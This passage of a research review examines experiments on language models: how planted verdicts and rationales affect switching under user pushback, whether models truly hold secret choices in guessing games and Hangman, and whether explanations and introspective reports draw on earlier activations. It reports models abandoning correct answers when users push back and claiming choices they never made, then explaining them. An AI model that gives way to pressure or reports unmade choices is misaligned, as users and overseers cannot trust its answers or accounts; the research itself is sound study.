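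The effect without pushback is clearest where the planted verdict was one that the model sometimes gave but usually didn't. There were 321 such combinations of story and model, across nine models. A model that ignored the planted text would have returned to its usual verdict 79 percent of the time. Subtracting the reductions that Huang and Zhang report from this figure gives the following rates:

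| Text in the model's earlier turn | Returned to the usual verdict |
|---|---|
| Ignored, as in a fresh draw | 79% |
| Bare verdict | 42% |
| Verdict with rationale | 31% |
| Verdict with doubled rationale | 29% |

The bare verdict accounts for 37 points of the drop and the rationale for another 10, so most of the drop comes from having taken a side. The extra 10 points could come from the reasons, the added length, or the text's resemblance to an argument, because the comparison includes no text of the same length without reasons. Doubling the length of the rationale made little further difference, which is weak evidence against length as the cause.

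The rationale mattered less when the user pushed back. In this test, the planted verdict was the model's usual one, and the measure was how much the pushback increased switching. When the user claimed to be fairly confident of the opposite view, adding a rationale reduced that increase by 3.1 points on average, and by 6.3 points in the five models that had room to improve.

Much of this small protection did not depend on the argument. In four Claude models, Huang and Zhang found that text claiming careful deliberation but giving no reasons protected the verdict almost as well as the rationale, with a gap of 2.2 points. They then tested two models with text that also left out the claim of care. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with the real rationale, by 14.2 and 6.5 points under two kinds of pushback. GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better with the empty text, but that text was 2.3 times as long as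 the rationale, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

Reasons had a larger effect on a task where the model could check them. Huang and Zhang had Claude Sonnet 4.6 track a counter through many rounds of arithmetic and say whether it ended above or below a threshold. They planted either the full correct working or only the final value and verdict. Pushback made the model abandon correct answers more often, by 4 to 6 points with the full working and by 17 to 32 points without it. The information route is visible in the replies. With the full working, the model typically rechecked a few rounds and kept its answer. Without it, the model started again from scratch and often stopped partway.

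The working also made the model less likely to correct errors. When the researchers corrupted one round and carried the mistake through to a wrong answer, the model corrected that answer less often than a wrong answer given without working. The gap was 29 percentage points under one kind of challenge and 41 under another. In 39 percent of the sampled replies, the model spotted the corrupted round or gave its true value, and in all of those it corrected the answer. On six new versions of the program, the working again made the model less likely to correct wrong answers, but the results were too uncertain to confirm that it also made the model less likely to abandon correct ones.

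Hidden reasoning may also make a model less likely to change its choice. Huang and Zhang replayed answers from GPT-6 Astra with and without its encrypted reasoning attached. On the six stories where the model was least certain, it switched under pushback in 8 of 360 replays without the reasoning and in none with it. All eight switches came from three stories, so the result is only suggestive.

In these experiments the justification arrived together with the verdict. Nobody asked the model to justify a choice it had already made and then measured whether it kept the choice. For the coding agent, that test needs an arm in which the reply to "Why did you choose this plan?" restates the plan without giving a reason:

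effect of the reasons = Y(why, own) − Y(why, restatement)

A restatement padded to the length of the explanation would control for length. In the invented example, suppose the agent keeps its plan in 64 percent of branches after the placeholder, 73 percent after the restatement, 74 percent after the padded restatement and 78 percent after its own explanation. Restating the plan then adds 9 points, the extra length adds 1, and the reasons add 4. Detecting the 4-point difference would again take about 440 states if the results vary as much as before. The researcher should also run every arm twice, once with an ordinary next message and once with a challenge to the plan, because the experiments on first answers and on moral verdicts both gave different results when the model faced disagreement.

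### The objection to placeholder replies

Subtracting a placeholder arm assumes that the placeholder has no effect of its own. But a reply as odd as "Acknowledged" may put the model in a situation that its training rarely covered. If the model drops its plan as a result, the explanation's effect will seem larger than it is.

The damage is limited to the split between question and answer. Suppose a more natural but equally empty reply would have left the agent keeping its plan in 68 percent of branches instead of 64. With the total effect unchanged at 0.18, the two parts become:

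| Reply in the comparison arm | Question effect | Answer effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Acknowledged" | 0.64 − 0.60 = 0.04 | 0.78 − 0.64 = 0.14 |
| More natural empty reply | 0.68 − 0.60 = 0.08 | 0.78 − 0.68 = 0.10 |

The objection can therefore be ignored when testing only whether asking changes the agent's behaviour, but not when testing whether the question or the answer is responsible for the change.

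The easiest remedy is to use several placeholders, such as "Acknowledged", "Okay" and "I'd rather not go into that", and report the range of answer effects. The two versions that Li and colleagues compared can't provide this range because they consist of the same word. Agreement among several placeholders is reassuring but not conclusive, since all of them could seem equally odd after a "why" question. On an open-weight model, the researcher can measure the oddness by comparing each placeholder's average log-probability per token with that of the model's own answers.

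Sampled neutral replies should be less strange. The researcher instructs the model to answer the question without giving any reason, then pastes the reply into a fresh copy of the state that lacks the instruction. It is hard to make sure that the reply is neutral. The deliberation text in the moral experiment contained no argument, yet it had most of the effect of a rationale. "I had no particular reason" is just as risky, because an agent that has denied having reasons may give up its plan more easily. The researcher would have to screen the replies and should fix the rule for doing so in advance.

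Transplanted replies are the most natural of the three, since a model wrote them as real answers. But they compare one answer with another rather than with no answer, so they are unsuitable for measuring the whole answer effect and better suited to finding out which part of an answer matters. When Huang and Zhang replaced a model's answer with another of its own that reached the same usual verdict, almost nothing changed. The largest shift in 30 comparisons was 4.6 points, and only one interval excluded zero, about as many as expected by chance.

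Even text from the same model can be an imperfect substitute, though. For the less usual verdicts, Huang and Zhang compared the models' spontaneous answers with rationales the models generated on request for the same side. On average, the two were about equally effective at keeping the models to a verdict, but in individual models the gap ranged from about 39 points in one direction to 36 in the other. A substitute that looks neutral on average across several models should therefore be checked again in the model under study.

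## Whether the choice existed before the model was asked about it

Asking an agent "Why did you choose this plan?" assumes that it had chosen the plan before it was asked. If a coding agent has announced a plan, the conversation at least contains a record of it. But a model can also claim to have made a choice that the conversation doesn't record. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A person tells a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, asks yes/no questions, gives up, and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the person has it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits just as well.

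Shanahan and his co-authors argue that this couldn't happen if the chatbot had thought of an object at the start. In their account, the model keeps open every object that fits the conversation, and each answer narrows the set. This is a thought experiment, without data. They also note that the shortcoming is easy to fix, because the chatbot could record an object in a hidden monologue or encode it in the visible conversation.

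### A choice compared with a tendency

Even if the chatbot had named the same object both times, that wouldn't show it had chosen the object earlier, because a model that strongly favours one answer will keep giving it whether or not it chose anything beforehand.

A prior commitment is a difference between runs that exists before the question. Two runs with identical visible conversations both have a prior commitment if one would answer "3" and the other "7" because of something that happened earlier in each run, but they only share a tendency if each would answer "7" 80 percent of the time and "3" otherwise.

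A researcher can measure the difference by starting several branches from each of many such runs and asking every branch what the model chose:

commitment = P(two branches of the same run agree) − P(branches of two different runs agree)

The models in this table are invented.

| Model | Same run | Different runs | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores nothing, answers "7" 80% of the time and "3" otherwise | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
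| Always answers "7" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Writes a hidden note, which has "7" in 80% of runs and "3" in the rest | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The figure of 0.68 is 0.8² + 0.2². If a model has fixed weights and retains no hidden reasoning, runs with the same token history are in the same state, so the commitment must be zero and no experiment is needed to establish this. Experiments can still show how such a model answers questions about a choice it never made, and whether it reports a choice accurately when there is one.

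This definition excludes a choice that is the same in every run. A model might choose 7 while processing the instruction, encode it in its activations and read it back later. Asking for the number again can't distinguish this from a strong tendency to answer 7, but asking different questions on different branches can sometimes rule out an early choice.

### Incompatible answers from one conversation

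*There is no one there*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of this kind devised by Gunnar Zarncke. A model running at temperature zero declares that it has secretly chosen a whole number between 1 and 100. The experimenter then continues the same conversation in two ways. A Mistral model's answer to the first question implied a number above 50 in one continuation and 50 or below in the other. No number fits both answers, and random sampling can't explain the difference because the temperature was zero. The post reports the same result for Claude Opus 4.6.

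The post treats this as evidence against consciousness in language models, which several commenters dispute. One points out that the model may have failed to generate a number rather than to store one, because its only source of randomness is token sampling and the game forbids it to write the number down. The commenter expects a reasoning model to pass the test by putting a number in its hidden reasoning and referring back to it.

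Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, asked about every possible number. Their fixed transcript has the user request an integer from 1 to 10 and the model reply that it has thought of one. They continued this transcript with questions such as "Is the number you're thinking of 7?", asking 200 times about each number. If the model has a number in mind and answers honestly, then even if the number varies between runs,

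P(Yes | "Is it 1?") + P(Yes | "Is it 2?") + … + P(Yes | "Is it 10?") = 1

Seven of the 17 models never said "Yes" to any number, which gives a sum of zero. Others came much closer to one:

| Model | Sum |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1.085 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |

A sum far from one rules out an honestly reported choice, but a sum near one doesn't show that the model made a choice and reported it honestly. A model with no number in mind would get a sum of one if it said "Yes" to a random tenth of the questions. So would a model that always said "Yes" to seven and "No" to everything else, and when the models did say "Yes", it was most often to seven. The August version of GPT-4o probably came close to one by luck, since its sum was 2.18 when the range had three numbers and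 0.08 when it had twenty. The results also contain at least one error, a sum of −0.005, since frequencies can't add up to a negative number.

### Changing answers read as changing beliefs

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tracked a model's supposed secret choice throughout a guessing game. The researchers gave the model ten numbers, labelled 0 to 9, and told it to choose one secretly. A second model tried to identify the number with yes/no questions. After every turn, the researchers asked the first model in a separate branch, "What is the specific target's index you selected?" The main game then continued without this exchange. Another version used words instead of numbers.

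Their main measure, the drift rate, is the number of times the named target changed divided by the number of turns.

| Model | Numbers | Words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

For these models, the named target changed at least once in 95 to 100 percent of games. The researchers ran the models at temperature zero, so randomness in their replies should not explain the changes. The researchers conclude that the models' internal beliefs about the target drift during the game.

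That conclusion assumes a belief existed before each question. But the model answers only after processing the question and a conversation that has grown since the previous branch. Its tendency to name a particular number depends on that text, so the tendency can shift even if there was never a target. Some shifts are also sensible play. If the model favours 21 and then tells its opponent that the number is above fifty, it has to name a different number next time to stay consistent. GPT-4o seems to have played this way, since it often changed the number it named, but a third model that checked the transcripts found no contradictions among its yes/no answers.

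In another experiment, Luo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep its probabilities for the ten labels close to those at its first branch. The drift rate fell from 37 to 14 percent, but the checking model found contradictory yes/no answers in every game, both before and after training. The model had become steadier at naming a target, though its yes/no answers still didn't follow from a single target. The percentages are consistent with only about 21 games per version of the model, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

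The natural control is to give the model a target and see whether the drift stops. According to the abstract, targets shift unless the model has its selected target in context, but the published tables include no condition with the target in context.

### Supplying the choice

Shkolnikov ran this control in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. He uses "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a later report or explanation of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed. To show the error, he imagines games played at temperature zero until the last question, with only the final answer sampled at a higher temperature. The answers may differ even though all the games were in the same state until then, so any difference must have arisen when the program sampled the final answer.

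In his experiment, a program gives a model ten numbered options and the instruction "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." The program then inserts "DONE", followed by five yes/no questions and their answers. Two of the questions together narrow the options that fit from ten to one, and the other three are true of every option. The conversation branches at six points, once before the questions and once after each. On each branch, the program adds a question such as "Which option did you choose? Answer with the index only" and reads the probability of each of the ten possible answers.

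He compared seven conditions:

| Condition | What the model reads | What the condition can show |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The instruction to choose secretly | Answers when no choice exists |
| C1 | Also "Your secret choice for this game is index 8" | Reporting of a supplied choice |
| C2 | Also a reason, that option 8 is even-numbered | Reporting of a supplied reason |
| C3 | Another player has chosen, and the model relays the answers | Whether it matters whose choice it is |
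| C4 | Its choice in an earlier, finished game was index 9 | Whether the model repeats any index described as its choice |
| C5 | Only "Pick one of them", with no "DONE" and no questions | Its ordinary preferences among the options |
| C6 | Five questions that are true of every option | The effect of a longer game that rules nothing out |

In C0, the answers were spread across the ten options and changed between branch points, much as Luo and colleagues had reported. In C1, the supplied choice received about 99.9 percent of the probability, and the drift rate was essentially zero. When asked separately for the option's value instead of its index, both models gave the supplied choice in all 160 cases.

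Shkolnikov also had the program sample a choice from the model and write it into the conversation. The model's later answers favoured that choice in about 99 percent of branches. If the program drew "3" on one branch and "7" on another, the model would almost always keep to "3" on the first and "7" on the second, even though the branches were identical before the draw.

C0 has no run-specific choice because its transcripts are identical, and this would be true whatever the answers had been. The experiment adds evidence that the question works, since the answers are scattered when there is nothing to report and accurate when there is. Neither the question nor the length of the game is therefore enough to make the answers drift.

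However, C0 is an imperfect match for C1. By the end of the game, only option 8 fits the scripted answers, so some of the drift is forced: a model that first favoured option 3 has to change its answer to stay consistent. C6 avoids this problem because its questions rule nothing out. Its drift rate would be a cleaner comparison with C1, but the main results don't report it separately.

The supplied choice was also easy to report because it was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to find and repeat it. Shkolnikov writes that the models can retain a hidden choice, but this choice was hidden only from the other player. To find out whether a model can hold a choice that appears nowhere in its text, experimenters have to examine or alter its activations.

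The opening instructions in the game by Luo and colleagues tell the model to set aside its other instructions when it sees the question about its target. Shkolnikov tested this wording separately and corrected his work twice, first because he had used a stronger clause meant for a different game, and then because his analysis had compared the wrong records. In the corrected results, the wording also changed the answers, but mainly when the model had no target. This makes sense, since a model without a target can base its answer only on the question and the rest of the conversation.

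### Explaining a choice made by a random draw

On other branches, Shkolnikov asked "Why did you choose that option?" and required the model to begin its reply with "I chose index N because", filling in N itself. Once a sampled choice was in the conversation, the model explained that choice. In C2, where the instructions supplied both a choice and a reason, the model gave that reason.

Suppose the program draws "3" on one branch and "7" on another, and the model then explains each choice. Both branches started from the same state and differed only in the draw, so neither explanation can identify anything in that state that led to 3 on the first branch and 7 on the second.

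An explanation could still be right about why the model tends to choose a number. If the model's explanation for choosing 7 is that 7 seems less predictable than 1 or 10, that may be why it gives 7 a high probability in every run. The experiment therefore counts against explanations of why one run produced 7 and another 3, but it doesn't show whether a model can explain its general preferences.

The fixed opening of the reply also limits the result. It let the program read the index automatically, so the experiment measured which option each explanation was about, not whether the reason was good. A model that has just read its own choice is unlikely to explain a different one. The reason in C2 was also visible in the text, so the model could repeat it.

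Shkolnikov's argument applies to runs that share their entire history, and two runs of a coding agent rarely do. An agent may write several paragraphs comparing plans before it chooses one, and that text differs from run to run. The agent can then already be committed to a plan when the developer asks about it, provided the text is still in its context. It may even be committed before it states the plan. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found that the probabilities of a model's possible final answers can stabilize before any answer is visible.

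### Forked games of Hangman and diagnosis

Baldelli and colleagues tested both systems that could hold a secret and systems that couldn't. In one task, the model hosted a game of Hangman. In the other, it played a patient with a hidden illness while a scripted player asked about symptoms. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into branches. They asked the model to reveal its secret in one branch, and in each of the others they asked whether a particular candidate was the secret. The five candidates were the revealed secret and four alternatives chosen to fit the conversation so far.

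Baldelli and colleagues sorted the games into five outcomes:

| Outcome | Revealed secret | Other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent | Confirmed | All denied |
| Over-confirmation | Confirmed | At least one confirmed |
| State substitution | Denied | At least one confirmed |
| All denial | Denied | All denied |
| Leakage | Already visible before the split | Not considered |

The next table gives the percentage of self-consistent games, with Hangman before the slash and diagnosis after it. Each percentage comes from 50 games at a temperature of 0.3.

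| System | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation only | 2 / 2 | 12 / 26 | 4 / 12 | 12 / 14 |
| Best of four retrieval memories | 6 / 4 | 14 / 50 | 6 / 20 | 8 / 28 |
| All hidden reasoning kept | 94 / 66 | 82 / 54 | 94 / 16 | 98 / 82 |
| Private notes, model decides when to update | 50 / 46 | 72 / 50 | 12 / 14 | 78 / 26 |
| Private notes, rewritten after every turn | 76 / 70 | 98 / 96 | 92 / 18 | 100 / 56 |

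The retrieval memories store material from the visible conversation and bring back whatever seems relevant. They don't record a secret the model never stated, so in Hangman they did about as badly as the model alone. The systems that did well kept the secret in text the player couldn't see, either saved reasoning or notes. The notes used about a tenth as many tokens as the full reasoning.

A chat with Gemini 3 shows how a model can choose a secret word and then lose it between turns. In the first turn, the summary of its hidden reasoning gave the chosen word as "GALAXY". When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the summary for the second turn gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini replied that there was no A. This is only one conversation, but it fits the explanation that the interface had discarded the earlier reasoning.

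The type of failure varied with the model and the game. GPT-OSS 20B typically denied every candidate, including the one it had revealed on another branch. GPT-OSS 120B did the same in the diagnosis game, but in Hangman it often confirmed several words. Qwen3 32B scored low in the diagnosis game because it tended to name the illness openly during play. This counts as leakage, and keeping the model's hidden reasoning couldn't prevent it.

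One odd result in the table is that GPT-OSS 120B scored 50 percent in the diagnosis game with a retrieval memory called Mem0, almost as high as the 54 percent it scored with all its hidden reasoning. This is possibly because the model often chose the same illness, sarcoidosis. If it names sarcoidosis whenever asked and denies every other illness, it passes without storing anything.

Small differences in the table may also be due to chance. The version of GPT-OSS 120B that kept its hidden reasoning first scored 82 percent in Hangman. When the researchers later varied the moment of the split, it scored at least 94 percent at every point they tried, including the original one. The version without private memory stayed between 8 and 18 percent.

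### Testing the impossibility theorem on a favourite word

The theorem mentioned earlier shows that a model with only the visible conversation can't guarantee both that it plays by one fixed secret and that the conversation leaves the secret open. Its notation includes H for the conversation so far, x for the player's next message and s for a possible secret.

1. The model draws its reply from probabilities π(· | H, x), which depend on nothing else.
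2. The rules of the game determine the correct reply, R(s, H, x), for each secret.
3. Hidden-state consistency means that there is one fixed secret for which all the model's replies are correct.
4. Public underdetermination means that, until the game settles the matter, at least two possible secrets fit the conversation.

The proof generalises the earlier example of "cake" and "cave", which need different replies to a guess of K although the model's probabilities are the same for both. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that no such model can have both properties.

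Suppose a model always uses "planet" as its secret and answers every guess accordingly. Its replies depend only on the conversation and the latest guess, and they are all correct for one fixed secret. After its first turn, the player sees six blanks, which fit "planet", "puzzle" and many other words. According to the theorem, no model can meet all these conditions together, but this one does, so the theorem is false as stated. The proof relies on how the model would have to reply if its secret were another word, but this model's secret is always "planet". The example is plausible, since GPT-OSS 120B chose "planet" more often than any other word.

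So the proof does need the secret to vary between runs with identical histories. The missing premise is:

5. For some history H, the secret is s in some runs and s′ in others, and some message has different correct replies for the two.

With this addition the argument works, and it also gives a minimum error rate. If the secret is "cake" in a fraction p of the runs with that history and "cave" in the rest, the model answers the guess of K wrongly in at least

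min(p, 1 − p)

of them. That is half the runs if the two words are equally common, 5 percent if one of them makes up 95 percent of the secrets, and none if the model always picks the same word.

The fifth premise holds when a model picks a word in hidden reasoning that the interface then discards, as Gemini apparently did, but it fails when a model never picks a word. Such a model can still satisfy the third condition in any single game by giving only answers that leave at least one word possible. The chatbot that Shanahan and colleagues describe plays this way. Forking the conversation can expose such a model, because it may confirm "cake" on one branch and "cave" on another. The forked test is therefore stricter than the theorem's definition of consistency.

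A model could even vary its word without storing anything, by deriving it from the exact phrasing of the player's opening message. The same opening would then always lead to the same word. The limit on a model with no private state is therefore narrower than the theorem suggests. Such a model can host a fair game and keep the word secret from an ordinary player, but not from someone who has the conversation and a copy of the model.

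With only the visible conversation, GPT-OSS 120B was self-consistent in 12 percent of its Hangman games, so it was not playing like the imagined "planet" model. But that imagined model would get a perfect score on the forked test, so a high score doesn't establish a prior commitment. To check for one, a researcher could start many games with the same opening message, keep those in which the model's first visible reply is identical (for instance, six blanks and the same sentence), and ask for the word on several branches of each game. If the model has a prior commitment, branches of the same game should agree more often than branches of different games.

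## Whether an explanation draws on the earlier computation

Suppose a coding agent answers "Why did you choose this plan?" with "Because the tests depend on this module." It could have produced this sentence in at least three ways:

- Retrieval: while writing the plan, the agent worked out that the tests depend on the module. Its activations kept a record of this, and the reply uses the record.
- Re-reading: after the question, the agent goes back over the plan and the code and works out why someone would choose that plan.
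- Composition: the agent writes the kind of reason that usually follows such a question, with little regard for this particular plan or code.

In a model with fixed weights, the earlier tokens fully determine the earlier activations, so retrieving those activations can't reveal anything that the tokens don't determine. Retrieval differs from re-reading because it draws on an assessment the model made before the question, whereas re-reading produces one afterward. This timing matters because the question's wording can't have shaped the earlier assessment, although it may still affect how the model reports that assessment.

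In an ordinary conversation the text and the activations change together, and all three mechanisms can fit the same reply. An experimenter has to change one and keep the other:

| Mechanism | Earlier activations changed, text kept | Text changed, earlier activations kept |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The explanation follows the new activations | The explanation stays the same |
| Re-reading | The explanation stays the same | The explanation follows the new text |
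| Composition | The explanation stays the same | The explanation changes only if the question or the choice it names changes |

The table is a simplification, because a model can access earlier text only through the activations it computed there. Altering the activations over the word "module" may therefore just make the model read a different word. For a cleaner test, an experimenter can alter the activations over a token that carries none of the content, and check that other changes of similar size don't have the same effect.

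### Confidence in an answer

Kumaran and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Gemma 3 27B, a model with 62 layers. They showed the model its own answer to a trivia question and asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They focused on two tokens, the line break right after the answer and the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its rating. They used the token after the line break as a control.

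| Intervention | At the line break | At the final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steering: add the difference between average activations on high- and low-confidence trials | Moved the rating up or down, most at layers 21–25 | Moved the rating, most at layers 30–35 |
| Patching: replace the answer's embeddings with averages, then restore the original activations at one token | Recovered part of the rating, most at layer 25 | Recovered nearly all of it, after layer 30 |
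| Noising: replace one token's activations with an average over trials | Partly disrupted the rating, most at layer 25 | Partly disrupted it, after layer 30 |
| Swapping: insert activations from a trial with different confidence | Moved the rating towards the other trial's, most at layer 26 | Did the same at later layers |

None of these interventions had a comparable effect at the control token.

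The swap changes the activations but not the text. Activations from any other trial might disrupt the rating, so the researchers also swapped activations between trials with the same confidence, matched for question and answer length. Swaps between trials with different confidence levels moved the rating further than these did, and in the direction expected under retrieval.

Patching comes close to the reverse test. It removes the answer from what the model can read and puts back only one token's activations. The measure is

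recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

At layer 25, restoring the line break recovered 24.3 percent of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4 percent for the control token. If a rating had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05, recovering 24.3 percent of the drop would raise it to about 0.27. If the model rated its answer only by re-reading it, restoring the line break should not have recovered any confidence.

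The researchers conclude that confidence forms automatically, before the model has any indication that it will be asked for a confidence rating. That conclusion depends on the order of the prompt. In the rating prompt printed in the appendix, the rating instruction comes after the answer, so the activations at the line break can't reflect it. But the prompt opens with a statement that the model will see a question and an answer it previously provided, which may suggest that an evaluation is coming.

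The answers also came from an earlier run, in which the confidence instructions came first. Only the text of the answers was copied into the new prompt, not the activations from the first run. So the experiments show that Gemma assesses an answer while reading it, before it reaches a request for a rating, but not that it made the same assessment when it first wrote the answer. The ratings from the two runs correlated at 0.63, so they shared about 40 percent of their variance. A direct test would have the model answer under a prompt that doesn't mention confidence, save its state, and ask for the rating in a branch that continues from that state.

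Kumaran and colleagues also traced the route of the information by blocking attention, the operation through which one token draws on earlier ones. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, they found:

| Blocked connection | Ratings changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon to the question and answer | About 10%, the same as for the control token |
| Final colon to the line break | About 21%, most at layers 30–36 |
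| Line break to the answer | About 20%, most at layers 22–28 |

The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. The researchers say this rules out the possibility that the model computes its confidence only when asked.

Their results with the full prompt look more mixed. When they stopped every later token from attending to the answer, 70 percent of ratings changed. When they let only the line break attend to it, 40 percent still changed. All the tokens after the line break belong to the request for a rating, so part of the assessment appears to involve rereading the answer once the request has begun. The researchers call retrieval the dominant route, not the only one, but even that may overstate its role for this prompt.

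The most important result for explanations may be that steering, patching and noising at the token where the model predicts the first word of its answer had no effect on the rating. The probabilities of the answer's words explained only 10 percent of the variance in the ratings, while the activations at the line break explained a further 38 percent. The model seems to retrieve a judgement it made about the finished answer, rather than a trace of how it arrived at that answer. If the coding agent works the same way, it could retrieve a genuine opinion of its plan that it formed before the question but that had nothing to do with why it chose the plan.

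The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, swapping and patching at the line break worked but noising did not. Probes could decode the model's confidence from many tokens of its written reasoning, especially near the end, so removing one copy of this information probably left others that the model could use.

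### Confidence compared with mood

Martorell and Bianchi's affect ratings, by contrast, mostly tracked the model's state after the question. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because every report depends on the activations at the token that produces it. In Gemma too, restoring the activations at the final colon brought back nearly the whole rating. All three mechanisms predict a strong association at that token, so only interventions on the earlier state can distinguish them. Those interventions barely changed the happiness rating and changed the focus rating somewhat.

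The difference could be due to what is being rated. Whether an answer is right affects what is likely to come next in a text, such as a correction, so that judgement is useful to a model even if nobody asks for it. A running record of its own happiness may be less useful.

The methods also differ. Martorell and Bianchi averaged their early reading over a whole reply, and a record that sits on one token out of 200 would contribute only half a percent to that average. A researcher could test for such a record by swapping the activations on the last token of a reply between conversations with high and low happiness ratings, then checking whether the ratings change accordingly.

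### Planting a concept and asking about it

Separating confidence from the answer it belongs to takes careful matching. Another approach is to add something to the activations that is unrelated to the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) added the activation pattern for a chosen concept to Claude models' activations. He told the model that someone might inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20 percent of the time.

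In one example, Lindsey injected a pattern derived from text in capital letters. Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the pattern. But in this design the injection continues while the model replies, so the report is about the model's present state, not an earlier one.

In another experiment, he came closer to asking the model why it had said something. He put the word "bread" into the model's own turn, where it made no sense, and asked the model about it afterwards. The model called the word an accident. When he also added a "bread" pattern to the activations before that turn, the model accepted the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's account of its intention depended on the earlier activations. It is less clear that the model consulted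 a record of an intention, because the planted pattern may have made the conversation seem to be about bread, so that the word fitted.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at layers 21 to 42 while it processed a fixed first exchange. They kept the resulting cache but switched the steering off before adding the question, then read the probability of "yes" without sampling. This is the saved-state design with an altered state, and the model can detect the steered concept only through the cache.

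The result depended heavily on what else the prompt contained:

| Background text in the prompt | "Yes" with nothing planted (false alarms) | "Yes" with a planted concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| A document arguing that models can introspect | 0.8% | 39.9% |

A document that merely encouraged the model to say "yes" would have raised both columns.

The researchers tried 24 combinations of background text and question. They scored each by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the rate of correct denials. Guessing would score 50 percent. On this measure, the scores in the table come to 50 and 70 percent. A vaguer question, about whether some concept seemed particularly salient, scored higher, reaching 84 percent when paired with meaningless filler text. Falsely telling the model that its weights had changed worked about as well as telling it the truth about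 its activations, so the model doesn't seem to detect which kind of change the researchers made.

Planting a concept might also make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. It shifted answers by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, by at most 8 points on matters of taste, such as pineapple on pizza, and by up to 25.8 points on questions people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest shift on the question about planted concepts was 39.1 points, but under several prompts, answers to that question shifted less than answers to the ones people often get wrong. Planting a concept seems to disturb answers the model was already unsure of, which could account for part of the apparent detection.

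Naming the concept is harder to explain in this way. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the planted one. They measured success as the mutual information between the planted concept x and the model's choice y:

I = Σ P(x, y) × log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

The mutual information between the planted concept and the model's choice is zero if the two are unrelated, and log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits if the model always names the right concept. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits at layer 62 of 64. The model identified "programming" 99.9 percent of the time and "death" 89 percent, but never "cats" or "bread".

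With the original question and no background text, the same measure was 0.61 bits, although the model almost always denied that anything was there. The probability of "yes" also rose in the middle layers and fell sharply in the last two or three. So a denial in the visible reply doesn't show that the information is missing. The results don't show that the model recognised the information either, since a planted pattern that persists in the cache could also steer a choice from a list. The researchers accept this limit and note that identification was best under prompts where detection was no better than chance.

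In their smaller tests on two other models, the document about introspection raised Qwen2.5-72B's balanced accuracy to 88.6 percent but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, which is worse than guessing.

### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7 percent, but neither model named the right concept more than 14 percent of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" in 75 percent of cases. An explanation of this kind would combine two of the mechanisms, drawing on the activations for the sense that something happened and on composition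 for the content.

They tested the division by placing the concept's name in the model's previous turn, where the model could read it. At one layer, correct naming in Qwen rose from 6.1 to 23.8 percent. Naming improved more than detection at every layer, and detection gained at most 11.4 points. This fits the idea that the models got much of the content from whatever was available.

Neither model raised a false alarm without steering, but the researchers ran only 30 such trials on Qwen and 50 on Llama, so the results are compatible with true false-alarm rates of up to about 10 and 6 percent. The questions they asked under steering are more informative. At a layer and strength where detection worked well, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29 percent of trials, and answered "yes" in 16.3 percent when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers,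 it reported an injection in another model as often as in itself. Detection stayed above all these rates at the layers Lederman and Mahowald selected, so there seems to be an effect, though one much smaller than the headline figures.

### Separating a planted thought from an odd prompt

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that injection tests normally include only two kinds of trial, steered and untouched. A model that could tell only that something was odd would get both right. They added a third kind, in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept.

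Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had distinguished steered trials from untouched ones better than chance, with few false alarms. But both often classified strange prompts as injected thoughts, which is somewhat reasonable because they had no option for reporting a strange prompt. When the researchers added that option, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injected", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

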